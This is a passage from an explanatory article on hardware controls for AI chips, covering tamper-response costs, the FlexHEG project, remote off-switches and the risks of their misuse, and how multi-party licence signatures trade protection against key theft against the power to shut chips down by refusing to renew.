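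False alarms that destroy chips would also be expensive. An owner with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a box, has 1,250 boxes. If each box has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the owner can expect to lose about 100 GPUs annually, worth $3 million. Erasing only the box's keys would cost much less, because the manufacturer could inspect the box and load new keys. But this would also help attackers, since a failed attempt would no longer ruin their chips. A reasonable compromise might be to erase the keys at any sign of tampering and destroy the chips only when several sensors detect it.

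Very little of this had been independently tested by late 2026. The published attacks on server memory and on PCs' replay-protected counters didn't involve an enclosure around an AI server. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found limited public information about the security of Tamper Sec's and Earendil's products.

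FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but the same essay reported finding no active FlexHEG project by early 2026. It attributes this to weak incentives to adopt such hardware and the large investment needed for something that may earn little. CNAS had suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. A prize would be a cheap way to start and would give buyers some evidence that doesn't come from the seller.

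### The off-switch as a target

A hostile state might want to use an off-switch to shut down a rival's data centres during a crisis, and a criminal group might threaten to do so for money. Either might be able to do it without visiting a data centre, by stealing the keys that sign firmware and using them to sign an update that disables the chips, if the owners installed it.

The government that controls the switch could also misuse it. Ansari says that concentrating this power would give chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, leverage that many importing countries would refuse to accept. He adds that established AI companies might influence the regulator, and that authoritarian governments could use such controls against their critics. Heim and his co-authors also warned about risks to civil liberties and about entrenching existing power. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot disable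 nuclear facilities remotely.

The usual answer is to require several parties to agree, as FlexHEG would for new rules. CNAS's December paper suggests that governments and companies could issue licences jointly. It adds that a licence needn't allow anyone to shut a chip down at will, and it opposes licences that would.

Shared signatures protect well against theft. If each of five parties has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of losing its key to an attacker, the chance that at least one loses its key in a given year is about 23 per cent, but the chance that three or more do is only about 0.1 per cent.

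Licences have a complication, however, because a chip stops when nobody renews its licence. A party that wants to shut chips down doesn't need to sign anything. It only has to refuse. If a licence needs k signatures from n parties, then n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys a thief needs to issue licences | Refusals that stop all the chips |
|---|---|---|
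| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity gives the best protection against unauthorised use, but it also lets any one party shut off the chips. A simple majority balances the two risks, although it doesn't help a country whose rivals hold most of the votes. Different rules for different decisions might work better. For example, three parties out of five could approve a new customer, while any two could renew an existing licence. Four parties would then have to refuse before an existing customer's chips stopped, but a thief with two keys could keep those chips running.

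Longer licences reduce the danger from a sudden refusal to renew. If a licence lasts 90 days, owners who renew early have almost three months to negotiate or find other chips, though a thief may also have that long to use stolen ones.

FlexHEG's permanent fallback to a limit on cluster size would reduce the damage further. A refusal might then interrupt a large training run without stopping a hospital or bank from using AI. But such a limit may become less useful as people learn to train models across many small clusters. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds.

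Even with such safeguards, governments may object to chips enforcing foreign rules inside their data centres. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers acknowledge that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. He found proposals for independent countries to share the authority to disable chips, but no detailed design.
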